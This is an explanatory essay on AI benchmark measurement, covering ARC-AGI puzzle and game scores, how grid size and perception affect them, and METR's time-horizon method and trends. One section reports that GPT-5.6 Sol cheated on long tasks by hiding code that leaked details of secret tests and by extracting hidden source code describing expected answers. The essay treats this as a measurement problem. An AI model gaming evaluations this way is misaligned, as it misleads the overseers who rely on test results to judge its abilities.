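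Large outputs give a model more chances to make a mistake, so voting should help especially with them. But o3 made most of its jump with just six samples. Using about 170 times as many raised its score by 12 points on the semi-private puzzles and 9 on the public ones. ARC Prize did not give a score for a single attempt, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much using six samples instead of one helped.

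An earlier result also suggests that the method of answering matters a lot. GPT-4o scored 9% on the public evaluation puzzles when it wrote out the grid directly. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached 42% with the same model by having it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and testing them on the examples. Part of the gain came from making so many attempts and being able to check them, and Greenblatt also gave the model pictures of the grids. But when the model writes a program, it also doesn't have to write out a long answer, as with the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-4o's low score evidently understated what it could do with other tools.

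### Better reasoning

ARC Prize attributed the jump to o3's ability to combine things it knew into a new procedure for each puzzle, which it said earlier models could not do. It speculated that o3 does this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, perhaps with a second model to judge which are promising. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought o3 might be just one language model writing out its reasoning, without any separate search. Mitchell concluded that outsiders did not know how o3 worked.

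In either case, o3 wrote far more than the answer required, averaging 56,000 tokens per attempt when even the largest output takes about 1,800. That gave the model room to try several rules and to go through a grid row by row, checking its copying. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test, models that reasoned in writing could carry out far more steps, even though the test gave them the plan. Written reasoning therefore probably helped o3 both find rules and handle large grids, but a single score can't show how much it helped with each.

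There is good evidence that grid size was not the only obstacle. The released o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, whose grids are also no larger than 30×30 but whose rules take more steps to work out. If reading and writing large grids had been o3's main remaining difficulty, it should have done much better. ARC Prize also found that o3 was wrong more often on puzzles where it used more tokens. Harder rules could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors, so this doesn't show that length itself causes errors.

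### Was the gain overstated?

The o3 preview solved many more ARC puzzles than earlier models, which was a real gain for anyone who needed such puzzles solved from text. But the jump in score probably overstates how much better it had become at finding abstract rules, though the evidence does not show by how much. Earlier models could already find many rules in small grids, and when Bober-Irizar enlarged puzzles that o1-mini could solve, it usually failed.

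Testing o3 on enlarged puzzles would help check the explanation. If its limit was about 4,096 cells, o3 should cope with enlarged puzzles that originally had up to about 1,024 cells and struggle with those that were originally larger. That result would confirm that size limited o3 too, but not how much of its advantage over earlier models came from size. To measure that, researchers would have to shrink large puzzles without changing their rules and give them to the older models. If o1-mini solved many of the shrunken puzzles but failed on the originals, its low score would mostly reflect grid size. Many puzzles couldn't be shrunk this way because every cell matters.

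Bober-Irizar also considers the objection that size isn't a flaw in the test, because an artificial general intelligence should be able to handle a larger version of a problem it already understands. People can recognise an enlarged picture without a special format, although someone had compared giving a language model a flat grid to asking a person to reason in four dimensions. A benchmark of general ability can reasonably count failure on large grids as a real weakness. But this weakness is different from being unable to find the rule, and a model's score can rise through progress on only one of them.

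Grid size no longer keeps leading models from scoring high on ARC-AGI-1. In tests that Beger and colleagues published in September 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the public training puzzles, although at least some of these models had probably trained on those puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four competition teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 by December.

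## Perception, reasoning and length in later ARC studies

A model that fails on a large grid may have misread the cells, missed the rule or made a mistake while writing out the answer. Bober-Irizar's enlargement test showed that size mattered for o1-mini but didn't separate these causes. Three later studies tried to separate them by changing how puzzles were presented to models or by checking the rule behind each answer. None of them enlarged a grid while keeping its rule, so they are better evidence about which ability fails than about how size affects that ability.

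### Describing each picture first

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) split each puzzle into two stages for models that accept both images and text. In the perception stage, a model saw one image at a time and described it in words. In the reasoning stage, a model received all the images with their descriptions and solved the puzzle. Nobody can work out a rule from a single image, so the researchers argue that any gain from the descriptions must come from better perception.

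The experiments used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids (the paper's example has 25 cells). In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two groups of drawings and decides which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver sees which objects make a board light up and predicts whether other combinations will. The table gives the share of correct answers from a weaker model working alone, with its own descriptions, and with a stronger model's descriptions.

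| Puzzles | Weaker and stronger model | Weaker alone | Own descriptions | Stronger model's descriptions | Stronger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o, o1 | 8.1% | 20.1% | 31.5% | 52.0% |
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.1% | 20.1% | 32.9% | 34.2% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o, o1 | 62% | 73% | 80% | 78% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o | 22% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 93% |

GPT-4o almost caught up with Claude when it was given Claude's descriptions. When it was given o1's, it closed only about half the gap to o1 on Mini-ARC. The researchers suspect that o1 had seen Mini-ARC in training, but o1 may just have been better at finding rules, since it is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not.

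Most of the gain remained when the researchers removed the images from the reasoning stage, so that part of the gain came from the written descriptions. The descriptions may have helped with more than perception, because describing every grid also makes GPT-4o write a lot before it answers, and writing out intermediate work helps language models on many tasks without images.

Wang and colleagues also classified failed attempts by their earliest mistake and found that about 80% began with misreading an image. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, GPT-4o working alone failed 44 and misread an image in 39 of those. With its own descriptions, it misread an image in 24 cases, 15 fewer, but it still failed 37 puzzles because reasoning failures rose from 5 to 13. In roughly half the cases where the descriptions prevented a misreading, the model apparently failed at reasoning instead. Eliminating misreadings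 would therefore have let it solve far fewer than 80% of the failed puzzles.

GPT-4o made these mistakes even on very small grids. Trouble with images evidently doesn't depend on grid size, so it can't be the same problem that Bober-Irizar found in text.

### Right grids and right rules

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same 480 ConceptARC puzzles as text and as images, and asked for the rule as well as the output grid. ConceptARC is a set of ARC-style puzzles that each use one simple idea, such as "inside" or "above". The researchers judged by hand whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designer intended, a shortcut that happened to fit the examples, or wrong.

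When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 at medium effort produced the correct grid for 77.1% of them, compared with 73% for people on their first attempt. Its accuracy fell to 5.6% when the puzzles were presented as images. The last column of this table, calculated from the study's data, shows how often o3 produced the correct grid when it had stated the intended rule.

| o3 at medium effort | Correct grid | Stated the intended rule | Correct grid when it did |
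|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 77.1% | 54.6% | 97% |
| Images | 5.6% | 30.4% | 10% |
| Text, with Python | 75.6% | 57.1% | 96% |
| Images, with Python | 29.2% | 39.0% | 52% |

When o3 found the rule for a puzzle presented as text, it almost always wrote the right answer. When the puzzles were presented as images, it found the rule for nearly a third of them but usually still got the answer grid wrong. It had to write the answer as digits in both cases, so most of the extra failures probably came from misreading the test image. The models often misjudged the size of grids in images. Python helped because they could use image-processing software to measure the picture.

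Other models were less reliable at producing the right grid once they had the rule. With Python available, Claude Sonnet 4 stated the intended rule but gave a wrong grid on 13.5% of the text puzzles, compared with 2.3% for o3. Some of those grids may have been right but badly formatted, since the researchers counted answers with extra brackets or commas as wrong. Some text scores rose when they accepted such answers.

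A model can produce a correct grid without understanding the puzzle. When o3 received the puzzles as text and could use Python, about 28% of its correct grids came with a shortcut or a wrong rule. The figure for people was 8%, although the researchers couldn't classify the rules behind about a fifth of people's correct grids. In one puzzle, the solver has to extract a shape from a patterned background. o3 instead looked for the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column, and cropped the grid around it. Other shortcuts relied on the digits that stand for colours in the text, such as green (3) being larger than red (2), which nobody could notice in a picture.

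The rule o3 stated may not be the one it used to solve a puzzle, though Beger and colleagues found that the rules usually matched the grids when puzzles were presented as text.

### Ways to write down a grid

Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, compared four text formats and several image sizes. They mainly used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which described one example grid from each of five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each description started with 100 points and lost points for every feature it misplaced, missed or invented, so a bad one could score below zero.

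The best format was JSON, which puts a comma between cells and scored 100 on four of the five puzzles. When the researchers wrote each row as an unbroken string of digits, Gemini placed a green dot one column too far to the right. When they wrote each column this way instead, it placed two dots one row too high. In both cases it seems to have miscounted positions in the string, an error that should become more common as strings get longer.

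Images caused different errors. A vision model cuts a picture into square patches, and if several cells share a patch, a single coloured cell can look like a block of two or four.

The fifth puzzle was a mosaic of 30 by 30 cells, and every format did badly on it. JSON fell to 30 points, and the best image scored 50. This fits the idea that large grids are harder to read, but the mosaic was also the most crowded and complex of the five puzzles, and its score included bonus points for noticing symmetry. Scores also varied widely between runs, so small differences between formats mean little. One image size scored −33 on the mosaic in one run and 45 in another.

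Wen and colleagues also had Gemini write instructions for one puzzle and then follow them. Combining text with an image gave a median of about 69% of cells correct, compared with 42% for an image alone. Neither result would earn credit under ARC's scoring. Gemini wrote separate instructions for each format, so a low score could come from poor instructions or from mistakes in following them.

### Where the three studies agree and clash

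All three studies found that the same puzzle can be easy or hard for a model depending on how the model receives it, but they differ on what this means for ARC scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that ARC-style tests understate how well models reason, while Beger and colleagues warn that scores on text versions may overstate it. The two groups partly agree, because Wang and colleagues presented their puzzles as images, and Beger and colleagues also think that accuracy understates reasoning when the puzzles are images. The o3 preview's ARC score came from text, so the warning about overstatement applies to it more directly.

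The two studies also place the failures at different stages. Wang and colleagues found that most failures began with the example images, before the model had any rule to apply. Beger and colleagues found many cases in which o3 had the rule but still got the grid wrong. Part of the difference comes from the models, since o3 reasons much better than GPT-4o. The rest may come from counting only the earliest mistake, which leaves out later ones.

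Models from 2025 did much worse when given grids as images instead of text, even though images keep vertical neighbours together and text separates them. Wen and colleagues found that images helped mainly as a supplement to text.

o3's 97% is the best evidence on the original question for text, the format in which models normally receive ARC puzzles. On simple puzzles, o3 rarely failed to write out an answer once it had the rule. But the researchers did not sort the puzzles by size, so o3 could still have been less reliable on the largest grids.

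### ARC-AGI-2: more rules in the same format

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, uses the same grid format as ARC-AGI-1. Its designers made the puzzles harder by requiring several rules at once, rules that apply in sequence, or symbols whose meaning the solver must work out. In one of the puzzles that Wen and colleagues used, coloured "guns" fire beams of light that change colour when they bounce off mirrors. In the test grid, beams also cross, which doesn't happen in any of the examples. Gemini could describe the example grid perfectly from JSON, so the difficulty lies in realising that the lines are light rather than in reading the grid.

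People need about ten times as long for these puzzles as for those in ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. The puzzles are therefore solvable, but a typical person would not necessarily solve them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, notes that ARC Prize's website gives average human performance as 60%, without making clear which puzzles that covers.

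eWeek reported that the first models tested on ARC-AGI-2 scored close to zero. The released version of o3 scored under 3% in April 2025, but by the end of that year ARC Prize had verified scores above 50%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list, gives model scores as of November 2026.

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Spring 2025 | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Spring 2025 | 1.3% | $0.004 |
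| Winner of the 2025 competition | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Refinement system using Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 54% | $30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 89.2% | not listed |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 95.8% | not listed |

More computing per puzzle clearly contributed to higher scores in 2025. Opus 4.5 cost 27 times as much per puzzle as DeepSeek-R1, and its set-up allowed up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, slightly more than the o3 preview had used per attempt on the easier benchmark. But GPT-5.2 then scored 15 points more than Opus 4.5 at a slightly lower price, so spending was not the only cause of the gains. The competition winner reached 24% for 20 cents per puzzle with a small model built for the purpose, though it faced a different private set from the commercial models.

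Top scores have since approached the maximum. GPT-6 scored 95.0% on the 120-puzzle set used for commercial models, and GPT-6.2 leads it by only one puzzle.

### Did ARC-AGI-2 have a size threshold?

Grid size probably doesn't explain most of the rise from 3% to 95.8%. Like o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from July 2026, did far worse on ARC-AGI-2 (10.3%) than on ARC-AGI-1 (53.5%). Unless typical grids in ARC-AGI-2 are far larger than those in ARC-AGI-1, something other than size must account for these gaps.

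Solve rates sorted by grid size would settle the matter, but ARC Prize's reports do not give them. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows whether that model passed each of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but gives no measure of their size. The grids are public, so someone could count the cells and repeat Bober-Irizar's analysis. Opus 5's results would reveal little, because only three puzzles went unsolved at both effort levels ARC Prize tried. Results from late-2025 models, which solved about half the puzzles, would be much more informative.

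There could still have been a threshold in the number of reasoning steps. If every puzzle needed the same number of steps, a rise from 3% to 95.8% would take a little over six doublings of the horizon under the half-life formula. The rise took 19 months, so the horizon would have doubled about every three months. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling time of 207 days on its own tasks. At that rate, there would have been fewer than three doublings in the same period, and the score would have reached about 60%. A threshold could have made the rise steeper, but ability on these puzzles must also have grown unusually fast.

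Training on similar puzzles may be part of the reason. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's designers suspect that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles. They cite a passage of reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched digits to ARC's colours, such as 3 to green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The passage shows that the model knew the format well, but not how much of its score came from that knowledge.

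### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

In ARC-AGI-3, length takes another form, because a game may require hundreds of actions over several levels.

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 people and kept 135. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted it only if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it (the higher of the two middle values when the number of people is even). Because only those people count, the baseline for the last level of a hard game may come from just two players.

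The squared efficiency score changes the effect of length within a level. Under all-or-nothing scoring with no repair, a model with a 1% chance of a fatal error on each action would complete 95% of five-action levels and 61% of fifty-action levels. In ARC-AGI-3, the player can often undo a wrong move or restart the level, so a mistake adds actions but need not end the attempt. A model that uses 10% more actions than a person scores 83% on the level, whether the person needs five actions or fifty. Five wasted actions reduce the score to 25% if a person needs five actions, but only to 83% if a person needs fifty.

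Length still matters across levels, because players must complete them in order and later levels count for more. For example, a model playing a five-level game might have the same chance of completing each level it reaches, and match human efficiency on every level it completes. Its expected score would then depend on that chance as follows.

| Chance of completing each level | Expected score on the game |
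|---|---|
| 50% | 12% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 96% |

If the model could attempt every level separately, its score would equal its chance of completing a level. When it has to play them in order, a 50% chance per level gives a score of 12%. On these assumptions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% would correspond to about a 42% chance per level, and GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the same set-up to about 88%. The score rose eightfold, while the chance of completing a level would have roughly doubled. These figures are rough because real levels differ in difficulty and neither model always matched human efficiency, but they show that playing levels in order can make the score rise much faster than the chance of completing each one.

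ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn no more than 4%. This holds for the level itself, but if stopping there ends the game, the model also loses later levels that it might have played efficiently. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after learning to solve the games. Leading models generally don't, so slow starts followed by efficient play may be common. If they are, the cut-off would lower the scores of models that take long to explore.

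### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores still below 1%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% in June and Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%.

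The rise comes partly from better models and partly from ARC Prize now also reporting results from the harness that preserves a model's reasoning. Its list does not say which harness produced each score, but the 99.95% it gives for GPT-6 matches the run with preserved reasoning, and the newest scores probably come from that harness too. According to The Decoder, François Chollet accepts this so long as the settings are available to all users and were not developed for the benchmark. The rise is steep even with the standard harness alone, on which OpenAI's models went from 0.2% in March to 62.7% in September.

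Preserving the reasoning also made long games cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, while its 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize reports that in games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens when it kept its reasoning. Human players cost about $13 per attempted game. In the standard harness, running Astra with no extra reasoning cost nearly twice as much as running it at maximum effort, probably because it made many more aimless moves.

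As with the grid puzzles, models may have failed early on because they could not see the game or because they could not work it out. The designers argue in *ARC-AGI-3* that perception was not the limit. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without help and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, so it could handle the format. But that harness let the model run Python code on the record of past frames. In Beger and colleagues' study, Python raised o3's image score fivefold by handling some of the perception, and it may have handled some here too. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with and without the harness.

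Some evidence suggests that perception improved first. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 interpreted the games as objects and systems, whereas its predecessor had interpreted them as pictures. Opus 4.8 got through early levels and then pursued a wrong sub-goal. The report describes selected games, so it suggests the order in which the abilities improved but doesn't measure how much each one mattered.

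By late 2026, the three ARC benchmarks ranked models very differently, as these scores from ARC Prize's list show.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, ties with Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-1 and trails it by two points on ARC-AGI-2, yet they are 70 points apart on the games. GPT-5.6 beats Sonnet 5.5 on both sets of puzzles but scores far lower on the games. Some of these gaps may come from different harnesses. The games also require exploration, which the puzzles do not, so length can't account for all of the difference. But the ARC-AGI-1 scores alone, where ten models on the list have exactly 98.5%, gave no reason to expect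 such gaps.

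## Suites of tasks timed with human experts

Ten models share a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the benchmark can't show which is best or how much they have improved. METR tried to avoid this problem by building one suite of tasks that take people from a few seconds to many hours, and by reporting the length of task a model can complete instead of the percentage it gets right. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives examples from both ends of the range. The easiest tasks include factual questions about a programming language's syntax. A much harder one, speeding up a Python tool that tests trading strategies, takes a programmer about eight hours.

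### From timed experts to a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For three people, this is the cube root of their times multiplied together. If they took one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes because one slow person affects it more. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses estimates from experts or the times of people who were checking the task for faults.

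Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If half the programmers give up on a task and the rest finish in three hours, its recorded length is three hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures would raise the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR then connects the model to a harness, fixes obvious problems on a small set of practice tasks, and launches six independent runs of every task in the main set. Each run has a limit on tokens and time. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and human reviewers decide how to score them. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

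METR then fits its logistic curve to the results. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon, t is the task's human time and β is the steepness. Suppose an agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 on the short tasks and 1/4 on the long ones, so they fall by a factor of 16 as the length grows by the same factor. The odds therefore halve each time the length doubles, so β is 1, and they are even at two hours, which is the 50% horizon.

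| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Real results don't fall exactly on such a curve, so a program finds the values of h and β that best fit all the runs.

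Because the curve uses every task, a model's horizon can change even when its results on tasks of that length don't. If the agent in the example completed 30% of the eight-hour tasks instead of 20%, a curve through the two points would put its 50% horizon at about 2 hours 48 minutes, even if it still completed exactly half of the two-hour tasks.

METR computes a 95% confidence interval for each horizon by resampling its data. It draws task families (groups of similar tasks), tasks and runs at random, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The interval contains 95% of the resulting horizons. A wide interval means the estimated horizon depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

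METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. If a bug made 2% of the short tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98% of them.

### The seven-month doubling

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It found that exponential growth fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date.

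The growth is visible without any curve fitting. By Lee's figures, GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, GPT-3.5 could do 30-second tasks, and GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025. From GPT-2 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 5,400-fold, or a little over 12 doublings in six and a half years.

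Those numbers would be hard to attribute to the choice of tasks. Smaller differences, such as whether the doubling time is seven months or four, depended quite a lot on which tasks were used.

### A new suite and the same models

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* announced a suite of 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of 53 others. It removed or changed tasks mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

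METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 long tasks, and the other 26 times were estimates. The old suite had only 14 long tasks, but 6 of them had measured times.

The new suite changed the estimated trend, as the doubling times show.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
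| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the least informative because METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used those models' old results in both trend lines. The difference is substantial for the period since 2023. Three years of growth at the old rate would make the horizon about 100 times longer, compared with about 330 times at the new rate.

None of this came from better models. METR estimated horizons for some models with both suites, and the next table gives seven of them.

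| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

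On the new suite, the older models' horizons were shorter and the newer models' were longer, so the trend line became steeper. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old suite and 61 times on the new one. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, which implies a doubling about every six months on the old suite and about every five on the new one.

The new tasks made at least one gain look smaller. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 2.1-fold on the old suite but only 1.5-fold on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one gives a 2.3-fold gain, which is larger than the gain on either suite.

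METR had also switched the software that runs the agents from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. To test whether this mattered, it ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and software. The horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
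| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Whether the tasks were run in Vivaria or Inspect made almost no difference on the new tasks, but on the old ones GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, probably because its prompts suited them. Switching to the new tasks lengthened o3's horizon with either system, by 23% with Vivaria and 53% with Inspect, so the tasks account for the increase.

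METR reached a similar conclusion about the trend. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which is natural without fixed rules for choosing tasks. The faster doubling time lies within the confidence interval of the old one (129 to 211 days), but this is less reassuring than it seems because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks here were the same. The trend lines since 2023 may also differ because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the two lines aren't based on quite the same models.

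The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise, though the improvement lasted about a month. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### When the long tasks run out

In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). This was roughly twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The top of the interval is about 12 times the bottom, a difference that equals about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to tell whether Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend, on it or behind it.

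To estimate accurately how long a task a model can complete, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. Its suite had few tasks that Opus 4.6 usually failed. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. The suite therefore still had some difficult tasks, but too few to set a firm upper limit on the model's ability. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours.

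A simplified curve fit shows why the estimate becomes so unstable. Suppose an agent completes 80% of two-hour tasks, and the longest tasks in the suite take 16 hours. The table shows where a logistic curve through the agent's success rates at two and 16 hours would cross 50%.

| Success on 16-hour tasks | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7 hours |
| 40% | 10 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 38 hours |
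| 70% | 420 hours |

If the suite had ten 16-hour tasks, each row would differ from the next by one task. Below a 50% success rate, one more success adds a few hours to the horizon. Above 50%, one more success can multiply the horizon by ten, because the estimate lies beyond the longest task, where there are no results.

METR's real estimates use many more tasks than this, but they have the same weakness. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to something like eight or 20. (The higher starting figure may predate METR's March 2026 correction to its curve fitting.)

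On an ordinary benchmark, saturation makes progress appear to stop. A time horizon has no maximum, so when a suite has too few tasks hard enough to challenge a model, the estimate can be far above or below the model's real ability. Someone looking only at the dots on METR's chart could easily mistake this noise for a sudden advance. METR added its warning about estimates above 16 hours when it published its result for a preview of Claude Mythos.

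Longer tasks would solve the problem in principle, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a task that takes four working weeks would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would accept such work, since a lot of them would have to leave their jobs.

### Cheating on the long tasks

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one case, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

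METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings, although all three come from one model and one set of runs. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

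None of the three rules is clearly right. An agent that cheats might also have been able to complete the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out such runs removed all the data for several long tasks, which METR needed most. The cheating mattered so much because the suite had few long tasks to begin with.

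METR does not regard any of the numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded from the general trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

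### The November 2026 update

By the autumn, METR had a suite with longer tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, focusing on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to the second half of the title, these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

The new suite contains more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

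Both news reports give the earlier doubling time as four months, which matches the 131 days that METR found for models since 2023, not the seven months in its original paper. The new figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is only slightly shorter than 131 days, and it is longer than the 89 days that the previous suite gave for models since 2024. It therefore confirms that fast growth continued, but it is not evidence of a further speed-up in 2026.

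A working week also roughly matches what the earlier measurements would suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring that to 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The match could be partly luck, because the same calculation from the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives a range of 20 to 250 hours.

The result came sooner than many people had expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra considered that forecast much too low. In April, Lee wrote that models would manage week-long tasks some time in 2027 if the horizon kept doubling every six or seven months. METR has since changed the suite, so the November result does not strictly test either prediction, but a horizon near 40 hours is at the upper end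 of what Cotra thought likely in January.

The main weakness of the new suite is that its human times are mostly estimates. If every estimate were double the true time, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would not change. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length. For example, if the times were right for short tasks but double the true ones for week-long tasks, older models would have correct horizons and the newest models would have horizons twice as long as they should be. The chart would then include a doubling that never happened, equivalent to nearly four months of progress at the current rate.

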